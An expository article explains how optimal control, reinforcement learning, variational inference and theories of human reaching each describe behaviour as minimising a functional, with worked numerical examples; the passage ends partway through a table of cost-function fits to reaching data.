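# Agent behaviour described as the minimisation of a functional: optimal control, free energy, reinforcement learning and active inference

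## What it means to say that behaviour minimises a functional

Several theories in engineering, neuroscience and machine learning assign a number to each way an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, might behave over a period of time. They describe the agent as behaving in the way that has the smallest number. In optimal control, the branch of engineering used to steer rockets and robot arms, the number is the total of a quantity such as fuel used or time taken. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, it is the total reward with its sign reversed. In active inference, a modelling framework from neuroscience, it is a quantity called free energy, which depends on what the agent believes as well as what it does.

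The pattern comes from physics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the law of refraction from the premise that light takes the path of least time. Pierre Louis Maupertuis extended the idea to mechanics in the 1740s, and thought that the movement of animals and the growth of plants also followed from it. Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed the calculus of variations, the general mathematics that the theories of agents still use.

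### A number for a whole path

A functional takes a whole function as its input, where an ordinary function takes a number, and returns a number. The length of a road is an example, since it depends on the entire curve. A function that describes an agent's states and actions over time is called a trajectory.

Suppose a point has to travel along a line from position 0 to position 1 in exactly one second. Write x(t) for its position and v(t) for its velocity, and let the functional be the integral of squared velocity:

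J[x] = ∫₀¹ v(t)² dt

Because speed is squared, bursts of speed raise the score disproportionately. Steady motion, x = t, has v = 1 throughout and scores 1. The path x = t² starts slowly and speeds up, with v = 2t, so it scores the integral of 4t², which is 4/3. The path x = t³ covers more of the distance near the end and scores 9/5, the integral of 9t⁴. In general x = tⁿ scores n²/(2n − 1) for n above 1/2, which is smallest at n = 1. But powers of t are a tiny fraction of the possible paths, and trying paths one by one cannot show which is best overall.

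The calculus of variations deals with all of them at once. Take a candidate path x and add a small wiggle to it, giving x + εη, where η is any smooth function that is zero at the start and at the end (the endpoints must stay put) and ε is a small number. With x and η held fixed, the score is an ordinary function of ε. If x is the best path, the slope of that function at ε = 0 has to be zero, whatever the wiggle. For a functional of the general form J[x] = ∫ L(x, v, t) dt, the slope is

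∫ (∂L/∂x · η + ∂L/∂v · η′) dt

Integrating the second term by parts moves the derivative off η, and the boundary term vanishes because η is zero at both ends. That leaves

∫ (∂L/∂x − d/dt ∂L/∂v) η dt = 0

This has to hold for every η. If the bracket were positive around some instant, a wiggle confined to that instant would make the integral positive, so the bracket must be zero at all times. The result is the Euler–Lagrange condition:

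d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

In the example, L = v² does not depend on x, so the right-hand side is zero and 2v must be constant. The only path with constant velocity and the required endpoints is x = t.

A zero slope is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one, so we check directly that x = t is a minimum. The score of t + η is the integral of (1 + η′)², which equals 1 + ∫ η′² dt because the cross term integrates to zero. Any wiggle η therefore adds to the score. For x = t², the wiggle t² − t adds 1/3, as expected. Real limbs and vehicles can't follow every curve, so optimal control adds their dynamics as a constraint.

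### Stationary is weaker than minimal

In mechanics the functional is the action, the integral over time of kinetic energy minus potential energy. Textbooks often call the governing law the principle of least action, but it requires only that the action be stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave it unchanged to first order. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) works out when the action of a particle moving in one dimension is also a minimum. For short enough stretches of motion it always is. For long stretches it is usually a saddle point, lower than along some neighbouring paths and higher than along others. It is never a maximum, a point that Gray and Taylor say Lagrange and their own earlier papers got wrong.

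They use the example of a rubber band stretched over a slippery sphere, along a great circle from the north pole. If the band stops short of the south pole, it snaps back however one pulls it. If it runs past the south pole, it still snaps back from a small local tug, but pulling the whole band sideways makes it slide around the other side to a shorter route. A flat table has no point beyond which this happens, which is why the free particle in the example above has a true minimum over any distance.

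For a mass on a spring, the true motion stops minimising the action after half a period of oscillation. Moriconi (2021) gives a short proof in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*. Adding a wiggle η to the true motion changes the action by the action of η itself. If η is a single arch of a sine curve across the elapsed time τ, this change is proportional to π²/τ² − ω², where ω is the spring's natural frequency. The change is negative once τ exceeds π/ω, but rapid wiggles still raise the action, so the true motion is then a saddle point.

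A system can therefore obey a variational principle exactly without minimising anything. The same may be true of agents in theories that take their mathematics from physics, so we need to check for each theory whether "minimises" is literally true.

### Policies, and the measures of probability

When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent can select only a rule for responding to what happens, not a trajectory. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the cost of each action in each state (reward is negative cost). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probability of each next state doesn't depend on earlier history. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the functional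 is now the expected total cost under the policy.

A delivery robot at a fork can go left or right. The right-hand corridor always takes 4 minutes. The left-hand one takes 2 minutes when a certain door is open, which is nine times in ten, and 12 minutes when the door is shut. Going left therefore takes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 minutes on average. A policy that goes left with probability p has an expected travel time of 4 − p minutes, so the best policy is always to go left. On the one trip in ten when the door is shut, this optimal policy produces a suboptimal trajectory, taking 12 minutes when the right-hand corridor would have taken 4.

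Later functionals also contain terms calculated from probabilities. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. With natural logarithms, a shut door with probability 0.1 has surprisal −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and an open door with probability 0.9 has surprisal 0.11. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, here 0.33. It is zero when the outcome is certain, and for two outcomes it is largest, at 0.69, when they are equally likely.

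The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares two distributions q and p over the same outcomes:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q · log(q/p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, under q, of the log-ratio of q to p. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are equal. If the robot's default behaviour is to turn left or right at random, a policy of going left nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.37 from that default, and a policy of always going left has a divergence of 0.69. The order of the two distributions matters, since the divergence of the random policy from the nine-in-ten policy is 0.51.

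### What can vary

Saying that behaviour minimises a functional requires specifying what varies while everything else stays fixed. This was the path in the example of the moving point, and it is the policy in a Markov decision process.

Some theories vary a probability distribution over whole trajectories. This is different from varying a policy, because some distributions do not correspond to any policy. The robot at the fork has three possible trajectories: left with the door open, left with the door shut, and right. A policy that goes left with probability p gives them probabilities 0.9p, 0.1p and 1 − p. If any distribution over the three were allowed, the minimum would put all the probability on the first, at a cost of 2 minutes. No policy can achieve that, because the robot does not control the door. The same difference causes problems in control as inference, which is covered later.

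A functional can also be minimised over beliefs. Suppose the robot has a sensor that detects draughts and gets a reading as it approaches the fork. The robot should then revise its probability that the door is open, and one can treat the revised probability as the minimiser of a functional over all the probabilities the robot might hold. This minimisation changes the robot's belief, and affects its behaviour only through whatever action the new belief leads to.

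### Two meanings of "variational"

Variational inference is a statistical method that varies a belief. Its name confuses many readers who know the word "variational" from mechanics. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes the method as two steps: choose a family of probability distributions, then find the member closest to a target distribution in KL divergence. The target is normally the posterior, the distribution over hidden states s that Bayes' rule gives after an observation o.

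The link with mechanics is direct. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) traces the name to Euler and Lagrange, and the appendix to *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) shows the shared procedure: perturb the distribution q by a small multiple of a test function, just as one wiggles a path, and look for the q at which the slope is zero. The one addition is that probabilities must sum to one, which a Lagrange multiplier μ takes care of. For the functional KL(q‖p(s|o)) the condition is

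log q(s) − log p(s|o) + 1 + μ = 0

for every s. The ratio of q to the posterior is therefore the same everywhere, and since both sum to one the ratio is 1. The minimiser is the exact posterior. No derivative of q appears in the functional, so the d/dt term of the Euler–Lagrange condition drops out and an algebraic equation replaces the differential one.

In practice hardly anyone minimises over all distributions, because the space of them has infinitely many dimensions, as *Variational Formulation of Particle Flow* (2025) notes. The usual remedy is to search a family with a few adjustable parameters, such as the Gaussians. This reduces the problem to ordinary minimisation over a few numbers, but the answer can be no better than the best member of the family. If the true posterior has two peaks, no Gaussian will match it. Similarly, in the moving-point example, someone who searched only the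 paths tⁿ with n of at least 2 would settle on t² and a score of 4/3, and nothing within that family would show that a score of 1 was possible. Another obstacle is that the KL divergence to the posterior contains the posterior itself, which is unknown, and variational free energy gets around this.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent minimises J" can mean three things. The training claim is that somebody built or trained the agent to make J small. The prediction claim is that the agent's behaviour matches the minimum of J. The mechanism claim is that some process inside the agent computes the minimum, for instance by scoring alternatives and comparing them.

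One of these claims can be true of an agent when another is false. An engineer who has worked out the average times for the fork can wire a robot to turn left every time. The training and prediction claims are true of that robot, but the mechanism claim is false, because the robot follows a fixed rule and does no arithmetic. If it is moved to a building where the door is always shut, it still turns left, which takes 12 minutes a trip when turning right would take 4. Only the training claim is then true. A second robot plans its route afresh each time but wrongly assumes that the door is shut on half of all trips. It computes an average of 7 minutes for the left, so it turns right, which takes 4 minutes, when turning left would take 3 on average. This robot does compute a minimum, but its behaviour does not minimise the actual average time, because its assumption about the door is wrong.

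Physics has the classic example of a principle that predicts behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it. Claude Clerselier objected to Fermat in 1662 that a principle of least time would attribute knowledge to nature, as though light had to compare routes before setting out. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) makes the same point about action, that nobody can claim an object "chooses" or "calculates" its path. *Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of Lagrangian mechanics, explains that the variational principle is equivalent to the Euler–Lagrange equations, which fix the motion from one instant to the next. Ordinary causes acting at each instant are therefore enough to produce a path that is stationary as a whole. An agent's behaviour could likewise minimise a functional without the agent calculating the minimum. Some animals and programs do plan, so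 whether they carry out the minimisation internally is an open empirical question, but a good fit to behaviour can't settle it without evidence from inside the system.

Every path minimises some functional. For example, the integrated squared distance from the observed path is never negative, and it is zero for the observed path itself. The claim that an agent's behaviour minimises a functional therefore predicts something only if the behaviour could have failed to minimise it, which requires a functional that is simple enough or was fixed before the behaviour was observed.

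A study of language models shows how much care these distinctions need. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, apply what they call a least action principle to agents built on such models. They treat the agent as hopping at random between states, measure the probability T(g←f) of each hop from f to g, and look for a potential V, one number per state, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

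S = Σ T(g←f) · exp(−½[V(f) − V(g)])

Hops to a higher potential add a lot to the sum, and hops to a lower one add little. The researchers vary V while the agent's hopping probabilities stay fixed, so the agent is not minimising S in any of the three senses.

Song and colleagues test whether the hops satisfy detailed balance, a condition from equilibrium physics under which the log-ratio of the forward and backward probabilities between two states equals the drop in V. In one task, a model received a word whose letters sum to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce another. Over 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645, enough for a proper test. Detailed balance implies that the log-ratios sum to zero around any closed loop. Song and colleagues report that all 140 three-word loops in the GPT-5 Nano data agree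 with this within sampling error. The loop test is the cleaner of their tests because it needs no fitted potential.

A second agent, which proposed formulas to fit data, made 50,228 hops among 7,484 states. The potential fitted to these hops correlated at 0.92 with the measured log-ratios, but the log-ratios came from the same hops, so the fitting itself may account for some of the agreement. The researchers then searched for an explicit formula for the potential. Under the formula they found, about 70 per cent of the frequent hops lowered the potential and 26 per cent raised it.

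An agent that satisfied detailed balance perfectly would, in the long run, spend most of its time at low potential but still sometimes move to higher potential, so it would not be minimising V. The loop test gives some support to this prediction about behaviour. Song and colleagues go further and suggest that the models have implicitly learned the potential, which is a claim about mechanism. The hopping probabilities can't establish that claim; someone would have to find V, or something that plays the same role, inside the model.

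## Optimal control: how a cost over time determines a trajectory

To take account of the dynamics of real limbs and vehicles, optimal control separates the state x(t), such as a position, from the control u(t), such as a force, and links them by a law of motion:

dx/dt = f(x, u), with x(0) = x₀

Once someone fixes u, the law determines the trajectory. The cost functional is

J = h(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ g(x, u) dt

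where g is the running cost, such as fuel burned per second, and h is the terminal cost, such as the distance from the target when time runs out at T.

There are two standard ways to find the minimum. Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated one in Moscow in 1956 and first used it to maximise the final speed of a rocket. It gives conditions that hold along a single optimal path. Richard Bellman developed the other, dynamic programming, in the United States in the same decade. It finds the lowest achievable cost from every state.

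A small example illustrates both. We directly control the velocity u of a point at position x on a line, so dx/dt = u, and we want x near zero. The running cost is qx² + ru², where q penalises distance from zero and r penalises speed. There is no terminal cost and no time limit. With q = 4 and r = 1, the total cost keeps growing while the point stands still away from zero, but moving quickly towards zero also adds a large cost.

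### Pontryagin's principle

Kohn (2009), in *A Brief Introduction to Optimal Control*, derives Pontryagin's conditions by letting x and u both vary and imposing the law of motion with a Lagrange multiplier. The law has to hold at every instant, so the multiplier is a function of time, p(t), known as the costate. We add to J the term

∫ p · (f(x, u) − dx/dt) dt

which is zero for any trajectory that obeys the law. Integrating p · dx/dt by parts moves the derivative from x to p, and the total becomes

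h(x(T)) − p(T)x(T) + p(0)x₀ + ∫ [H(x, u, p) + x · dp/dt] dt

where H = g + p·f is the Hamiltonian. No derivative of x remains, so we can treat each instant separately. Small changes to x at time t leave the total unchanged to first order only if

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

and small changes to the endpoint x(T) give p(T) = h′(x(T)). Finally, u must minimise H at each instant. This last condition also covers controls with limits, such as an engine at full throttle, where the slope of H need not be zero.

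The costate is the extra future cost per unit of a small increase in x. The Hamiltonian therefore adds the immediate cost of a control to its effect on later costs. In discrete time, the costates are calculated backwards from the final step, as *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. Each costate is the derivative of the present reward with respect to x, plus the next costate multiplied by the derivative of the dynamics with respect to x.

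In the example, H = 4x² + u² + pu. Minimising over u gives u = −p/2, and the costate equation is dp/dt = −8x. Together they give

d²x/dt² = du/dt = −½ · dp/dt = 4x

The solutions are combinations of e^(2t) and e^(−2t). A nonzero e^(2t) term would make the total cost infinite, so x = x₀e^(−2t) and u = −2x. The running cost is then 4x² + 4x² = 8x₀²e^(−4t), which integrates to a total cost of 2x₀².

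A deadline makes the problem harder to solve numerically, because we know x only at the start and p only at the end. The obvious method, called shooting, is to guess p(0), simulate forwards, and correct the guess using the error in p(T). In the example with a deadline of T = 5, an error in p(0) grows by a factor of cosh(10), about 11,000, so a guess that is wrong by 0.001 misses the final condition by 11. According to the lecture notes *Chapter 4 Continuous-time Optimal Control*, shooting often needs a good first guess for this reason. The notes also describe a remedy that splits the time into short intervals and matches the solutions where the intervals meet.

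Like the Euler–Lagrange condition, Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but don't guarantee a minimum. Suppose a robot with a maximum speed of 1 has to leave a corridor with exits at −1 and 1 as soon as possible. If it starts at 0.2, it needs at least 0.8 units of time to reach the right-hand exit and 1.2 to reach the left-hand one. Heading left at full speed still satisfies the conditions, because no small change to that plan gets the robot out sooner. If the dynamics are linear and the costs convex, as in the example of the point, satisfying the conditions is enough to guarantee a minimum.

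### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

Bellman's method starts from the value function V(t, x), the lowest cost still attainable from state x at time t. If a path is optimal, then whatever remains of it after a short time δ must be optimal from the state it has reached, since otherwise we could swap in a better ending and lower the total. Hence

V(t, x) = min over u of [g(x, u)·δ + V(t + δ, x + f(x, u)·δ)]

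For small δ, the second term is approximately V + δ·∂V/∂t + δ·f·∂V/∂x. Cancelling V from both sides and dividing by δ gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

0 = min over u of [g + ∂V/∂t + f·∂V/∂x], with V(T, x) = h(x)

The terms g + f·∂V/∂x are the Hamiltonian with ∂V/∂x in place of the costate p. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) notes that the costate along an optimal trajectory equals the slope of the value function V wherever that slope exists. Pontryagin's method finds this slope along one path, without finding V everywhere as Bellman's method does.

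In the example there is no deadline, so V doesn't depend on t. Trying V = Sx² turns the equation into

0 = min over u of [qx² + ru² + 2Sxu]

The minimum is at u = −(S/r)x, and substituting it back leaves q = S²/r. So S = √(qr), since the cost can't be negative, and

V = √(qr)·x², u = −√(q/r)·x

With q = 4 and r = 1 the value is 2x² and the control is −2x, in agreement with Pontryagin's method. We can also check directly that this is a minimum. Completing the square gives

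qx² + ru² = r(u + √(q/r)·x)² − d/dt[√(qr)·x²]

Any control with a finite total cost brings x to zero eventually, so integrating over all time yields

J = √(qr)·x₀² + r ∫ (u + √(q/r)·x)² dt

Every departure from the optimal rule increases the cost. For example, u = −x, which is too slow, and u = −4x, which is too fast, both give a cost of 2.5x₀².

The value function V falls along the optimal path at the same rate as the point incurs cost. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that this makes it a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system settles at its target. But a rule can make V fall without minimising J. Under u = −4x, 2x² falls faster from every position than under the optimal rule, yet the total cost is higher. So moving steadily downhill on some function doesn't by itself show that a system minimises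 a cost over time.

Behaviour also does not uniquely determine the cost. For example, doubling both q and r doubles the cost but leaves the rule unchanged. Rudolf Kalman asked more generally which costs a given rule minimises. An engineer can choose q and r, but researchers who study human movement have to propose a cost and test it against data.

Sometimes the cost doesn't determine the behaviour either. *Chapter 4 Continuous-time Optimal Control* describes a point with a top speed of 1 whose only cost is its squared distance from zero at the deadline. If it starts 1 unit away with 3 seconds left, it can wait, overshoot or go straight there, and all of these are optimal as long as it is at zero at the deadline. We can therefore predict from the cost where the point ends up, but almost nothing about how it gets there.

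### Noise turns the plan into a policy

Without noise, we can store the answer as a plan, u = −2x₀e^(−2t), or as a rule, u = −2x, and get the same motion. Now suppose random knocks push the point about, so that without correction its position would have variance σ²t. The plan doesn't use the point's actual position, so the errors accumulate and the expected running cost due to noise is 4σ²t, which reaches 40σ² per second after 10 seconds. The rule pulls the point back after every knock, so the expected cost due to noise never exceeds 2σ² per second.

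As with the delivery robot at the fork, we vary the policy to minimise an expected cost. With noise, the total cost over unlimited time would be infinite, so we minimise the average cost per second or give later costs less weight. Jones, in *Elements of Stochastic Optimal Control*, shows that noise adds a term to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, equal to half the variance of the noise per unit time multiplied by the second derivative of V. In the example, the second derivative is 4 everywhere, so the extra term is a constant 2σ² and the best rule is still u = −2x. In nonlinear problems, noise usually changes the best rule.

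Often the agent can't observe the state exactly. *Application of the Free Energy Principle to Estimation and Control* (van de Laar, Özçelikkale and Wymeersch, 2021) defines the policy for this case as a mapping from all the measurements so far to a control. When the dynamics are linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the agent can estimate the state first and then apply the control rule as if the estimate were correct. This separation isn't valid in general, because an action may also affect how much the agent learns about the state. Model-predictive control is a common compromise between plans and policies. The agent computes a plan over a limited horizon, carries out only its first step, takes a new measurement and plans again.

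### The Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process time moves in steps, and the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′)]

Here c is the cost of action a in state s, p(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. The equation is the same recursion as before, with a sum over possible next states.

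Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section has a battery that is either full or low. With a full battery, a delivery costs 1 and leaves the battery low half the time. With a low battery, the robot can recharge, which costs 4 and fills the battery, or limp through a delivery, which costs 3 and leaves the battery low. We take γ = ½ for round numbers, although values near 1 are usual in practice. The equations are

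V(full) = 1 + ½·[½V(full) + ½V(low)]

V(low) = min of 4 + ½V(full) and 3 + ½V(low)

A method called policy iteration solves them. Here it starts with the policy of always limping, which costs 6 from a low battery and 3.33 from a full one. Given these values, recharging once from a low battery would cost 4 + ½ × 3.33 = 5.67, which is less than 6, so the policy changes to recharging. The new policy costs 5.6 from low and 3.2 from full. Limping once from low would now cost 3 + ½ × 5.6 = 5.8, which is more than 5.6, so no further improvement is possible. Recharging has the lower total cost even though its immediate cost is 4, compared with 3 for limping.

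In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) identify three assumptions that the recursion depends on: the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, the total cost builds up step by step, and the way of averaging over random outcomes is compatible with both. If the robot were penalised for visiting the same office twice, the state would have to include a record of its past visits as well as its position.

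### Occupancy

Another way to calculate the cost of a policy is to count how often the robot does each thing. The occupancy of a policy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

summed over all steps from t = 0. The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to one. For a robot that starts with a low battery and always recharges, the occupancy is 0.6 for recharging and 0.4 for delivering on a full battery. The expected cost is

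J = Σ d(s, a)·c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

which here is (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) / 0.5 = 5.6, as before.

The expected cost is thus a linear functional of occupancy, and so is the expected reward. If the robot tosses a coin once at the start and then either always recharges or always limps, its occupancy is the average of the two, and its expected cost is 5.8, halfway between 5.6 and 6. The expected cost is not linear in the policy, since a robot that tosses a new coin every time its battery is low has an expected cost of 5.75 rather than 5.8.

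The possible occupancies also satisfy linear constraints, because the robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme, and a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted set. The corners correspond to policies without randomness, so an agent that minimises expected cost never needs to randomise. No choice of costs can make variety valuable for its own sake, because that requires a nonlinear functional of occupancy, which some theories in later sections use.

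### Reinforcement learning

Policy iteration requires the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't know them, so it estimates what it needs from experience. The functional is still the expected discounted cost, usually written as a reward to maximise.

One way, called temporal-difference learning, is to learn the value function from single steps. Suppose the robot's current estimates under its policy are 3 for a full battery and 5 for a low one. It makes a delivery at a cost of 1 and finds the battery low. This step gives a new estimate of 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 for the full state, so the robot moves its old estimate part of the way there, say from 3 to 3.05. Over many deliveries, the updates average the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, as the Bellman equation requires.

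Another way is to adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network that outputs the probability π of each action. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of the expected cost:

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ · Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero and the agent can estimate the slope from its own experience. Actor–critic algorithms combine the two approaches by using a learned estimate of Q (the critic) to adjust the policy (the actor).

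Many programs leave out the factor γᵗ in this formula while keeping the discount inside Q. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. In a gradient, the rate at which the first component changes with θ₂ must equal the rate at which the second component changes with θ₁. In a two-step task with one parameter per step, these rates differ by a quantity proportional to 1 − γ, so for any γ below 1 the update is not the gradient of any function.

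In another of their examples, the shortened update drives the policy towards the worst possible result, by both the discounted objective and total reward. The agent has to use the same action probabilities in every state. Always choosing action 1 earns 1, then −2, then 100, while always choosing action 2 earns the same amounts with the signs reversed. With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so action 1 is better by both measures. But the shortened update gives full weight to the second step, where action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns 2, and this pushes the policy towards action 2.

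Nota and Thomas checked eight popular algorithms, and all of them left out the factor. Only one of the papers mentioned it. The proof covers the plain form of the update, and most of these algorithms modify it in other ways, so the proof doesn't show that they fail to optimise anything. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward, which is often what practitioners care about anyway. The methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. Still, "this agent was trained to maximise discounted reward" is often only roughly true, even as a claim about training.

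### Where the method breaks

The value function V assigns a value to every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. With 100 grid points per variable, a table of values would have 10²⁸ entries. Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality. Problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs avoid it because V is then exactly quadratic, so 105 coefficients are enough for 14 variables. For other large problems, researchers usually approximate V with a neural network, but they lose the guarantees of exact methods. Temporal-difference learning, for example, can diverge with nonlinear approximations.

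Pontryagin's method avoids the table, but it can return a path that is only locally best, like the longer way out of the corridor. Policy gradients have the same weakness, since they stop wherever the slope is zero. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation compares all paths, but the derivative it uses, ∂V/∂x, can fail to exist where the best choice switches. In the corridor, this happens in the middle, where V = 1 − |x| has a kink. Away from the kink, the equation requires only that V have a slope of 1 or −1, so any zigzag with those slopes that reaches zero at both exits satisfies it too. Kohn describes the same problem in a square and explains that mathematicians resolved it in the early 1980s with a stricter definition of a solution, the viscosity solution, which picks out the true value function.

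The dynamics may also be unknown, or different from the model. Reinforcement learning can work without a model, but it may need millions of trials, which are easy to run in a simulator and often impossible on a real machine. Adaptive control, an older engineering approach, adjusts a controller as it runs so that the system keeps following a reference model, and puts stability ahead of optimality. Vernade and colleagues explain this priority by saying that the control literature is full of designs that are optimal in theory but too fragile to use. Even the rule u = −2x can fail in this way. If the sensor reports the position with a delay of more than π/4 seconds, about 0.79, the point overshoots zero by more each time.

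## Human arm movements: which cost functional predicts them

A person can reach for a cup along many paths and at many speeds, yet reaches vary little between people or between attempts. When the hand moves across a tabletop, its path is nearly straight and its speed over time follows a bell-shaped curve. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to explain this regularity by proposing costs that reaching might minimise. Reaching is a good test case because cameras can record the whole trajectory and the mechanics of the arm are well understood.

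### Minimum jerk

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, modelled reaching with a functional that involves only the motion of the hand. For a movement along a line lasting T seconds, it is

J[x] = ∫₀ᵀ (d³x/dt³)² dt

To find the minimum, we add a small wiggle εη to the path, as before. The slope of J at ε = 0 is twice the integral of x‴η‴, and integrating by parts three times moves all the derivatives onto x. The sixth derivative of x must therefore be zero, so x is a polynomial of degree five. Its six coefficients follow from six conditions, namely the position, velocity and acceleration at each end. If the hand starts and finishes at rest with no acceleration, the fraction of the distance covered is

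10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵

where τ = t/T is the fraction of the time elapsed. *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives this solution together with its speed profile, which is 30τ²(1 − τ)² times the mean speed. The profile is a symmetrical bell. At its peak, halfway through the movement, the hand moves at 30/16 = 1.875 times its mean speed. Nothing in this number is adjustable, so a measurement could contradict it. Penalising squared acceleration instead of squared jerk, for example, would give a ratio of 1.5.

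In two dimensions the same polynomial applies to each coordinate, so the predicted path is a straight line. Flash and Hogan reported that the model matched the general form and the measured details of arm movements in a plane.

The model doesn't predict how long a reach takes. The minimum of J for a reach of distance D and duration T is 720D²/T⁵, so doubling the duration divides this minimum by 32, and no finite duration minimises J. Researchers have to take the duration from the data or add a penalty for time.

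### Why rival costs fit the same reaches

The minimum-jerk cost does not include the mass of the arm or the forces that move it. Uno, Kawato and Suzuki proposed in 1989 that people minimise the squared rate of change of the torques at the joints. For a single joint with constant inertia and no gravity or friction, torque is proportional to angular acceleration, so its rate of change is proportional to angular jerk and the two theories make identical predictions. The predictions differ when several joints move together, because the motion of the forearm then exerts torques on the upper arm.

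In 1998, Harris and Wolpert proposed that people choose the motor commands that minimise the variance of the hand's final position. Larger commands produce larger random errors, an effect called signal-dependent noise. This cost too favours smooth movement, although it has no term for smoothness. If the variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the command, one command of size 10 adds 100 units of variance, while two commands of size 5 add only 50 in total. A minimum-variance reach therefore spreads its effort over time. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review from 2025, describes signal-dependent noise as the basis of a single cost for both eye and arm movements.

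All three theories predict roughly straight paths and bell-shaped speeds for reaches to a point in the horizontal plane. The task fixes the hand's start and end positions and requires it to be at rest at both, so any cost that penalises abrupt changes predicts much the same movement. Even the minimum-acceleration and minimum-jerk curves, whose peak speeds differ by a quarter, never differ in position at any moment by more than 5.4 per cent of the reach distance. In a 30 cm reach that is 1.6 cm, which ordinary variation between reaches can easily hide. In *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020) simulated reaches to a point under a range of costs and found that almost all the costs produced both features.

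### Optimal feedback control

Minimum jerk and minimum torque change each specify one best trajectory, as though the arm followed a stored plan. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that people instead use a policy that responds to the current estimate of the arm's state. The policy minimises a cost that combines failure at the task with effort, so it corrects an error only if the error harms the task. Any other correction would take effort without improving performance.

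Suppose someone presses on a scale with two fingers and has to produce a total force of 10 newtons. Noise adds errors e₁ and e₂ to the two forces, and the person can add corrections u₁ and u₂. Let the cost be

(e₁ + e₂ + u₁ + u₂)² + ½(u₁² + u₂²)

Setting both slopes to zero gives u₁ = u₂ = −0.4(e₁ + e₂). If one finger presses 1 newton too hard and the other 1 newton too softly, the total is right and the best policy makes no correction. If both press 1 newton too hard, each reduces its force by 0.8 newtons. When the errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, these corrections reduce the variance of the total from 2 to 0.08 but leave the variance of the difference between the fingers at 2. Correcting 80 per cent of each finger's own error would make the total equally accurate, but would double the expected sum of squared corrections from 0.64 to 1.28.

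The theory therefore predicts that movements will vary mostly in directions that don't matter for the task. A cost that specifies only one best trajectory doesn't predict how movements will vary.

### Reaching for a bar

To test this prediction and separate the rival costs, researchers need a task that lets people choose part of the movement themselves. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, had 20 people reach for a vertical bar. The bar was 2.5 metres high, too long for them to see its ends without moving their head or trunk. Each person sat with a shoulder 85 per cent of an arm's length from the bar, looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it in a single movement. The researchers did not tell them how high to aim. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for a total of 2,000 reaches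 across the group.

People touched the bar at preferred heights, which depended on their starting posture, rather than along its whole length. But from one reach to the next, the finger's landing height varied three times as much as its front-to-back position, where an error would mean missing the bar. Optimal feedback control predicts this pattern, but the evidence for the theory is weak because people could have picked a slightly different height each time and followed a fixed plan to it. The bar may also have stopped fingers that would have travelled too far. A stronger test would be to push the arm up or down in mid-reach and see whether it returned to its original height.

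Berret and colleagues then tested eight candidate costs from earlier work, singly and in combination, to see which best predicted each person's average path.

| Cost | What it penalises | Fit to the paths on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration | Squared acceleration of the joint angles | Among the best |
| Joint jerk | Squared jerk of the joint angles | Among the best |
| Energy | Mechanical work of the joint torques, counting braking as positive | Among the best |
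| Geodesic | Length of the path through joint angles, weighted by the arm's inertia | Moderate |
| Hand jerk | Squared jerk of the hand | Moderate |
| Torque change | Squared rate of change of the torques | Poor |
| Effort | Squared neural commands to the muscles | Poor |
| Torque | Squared torques | Worst |

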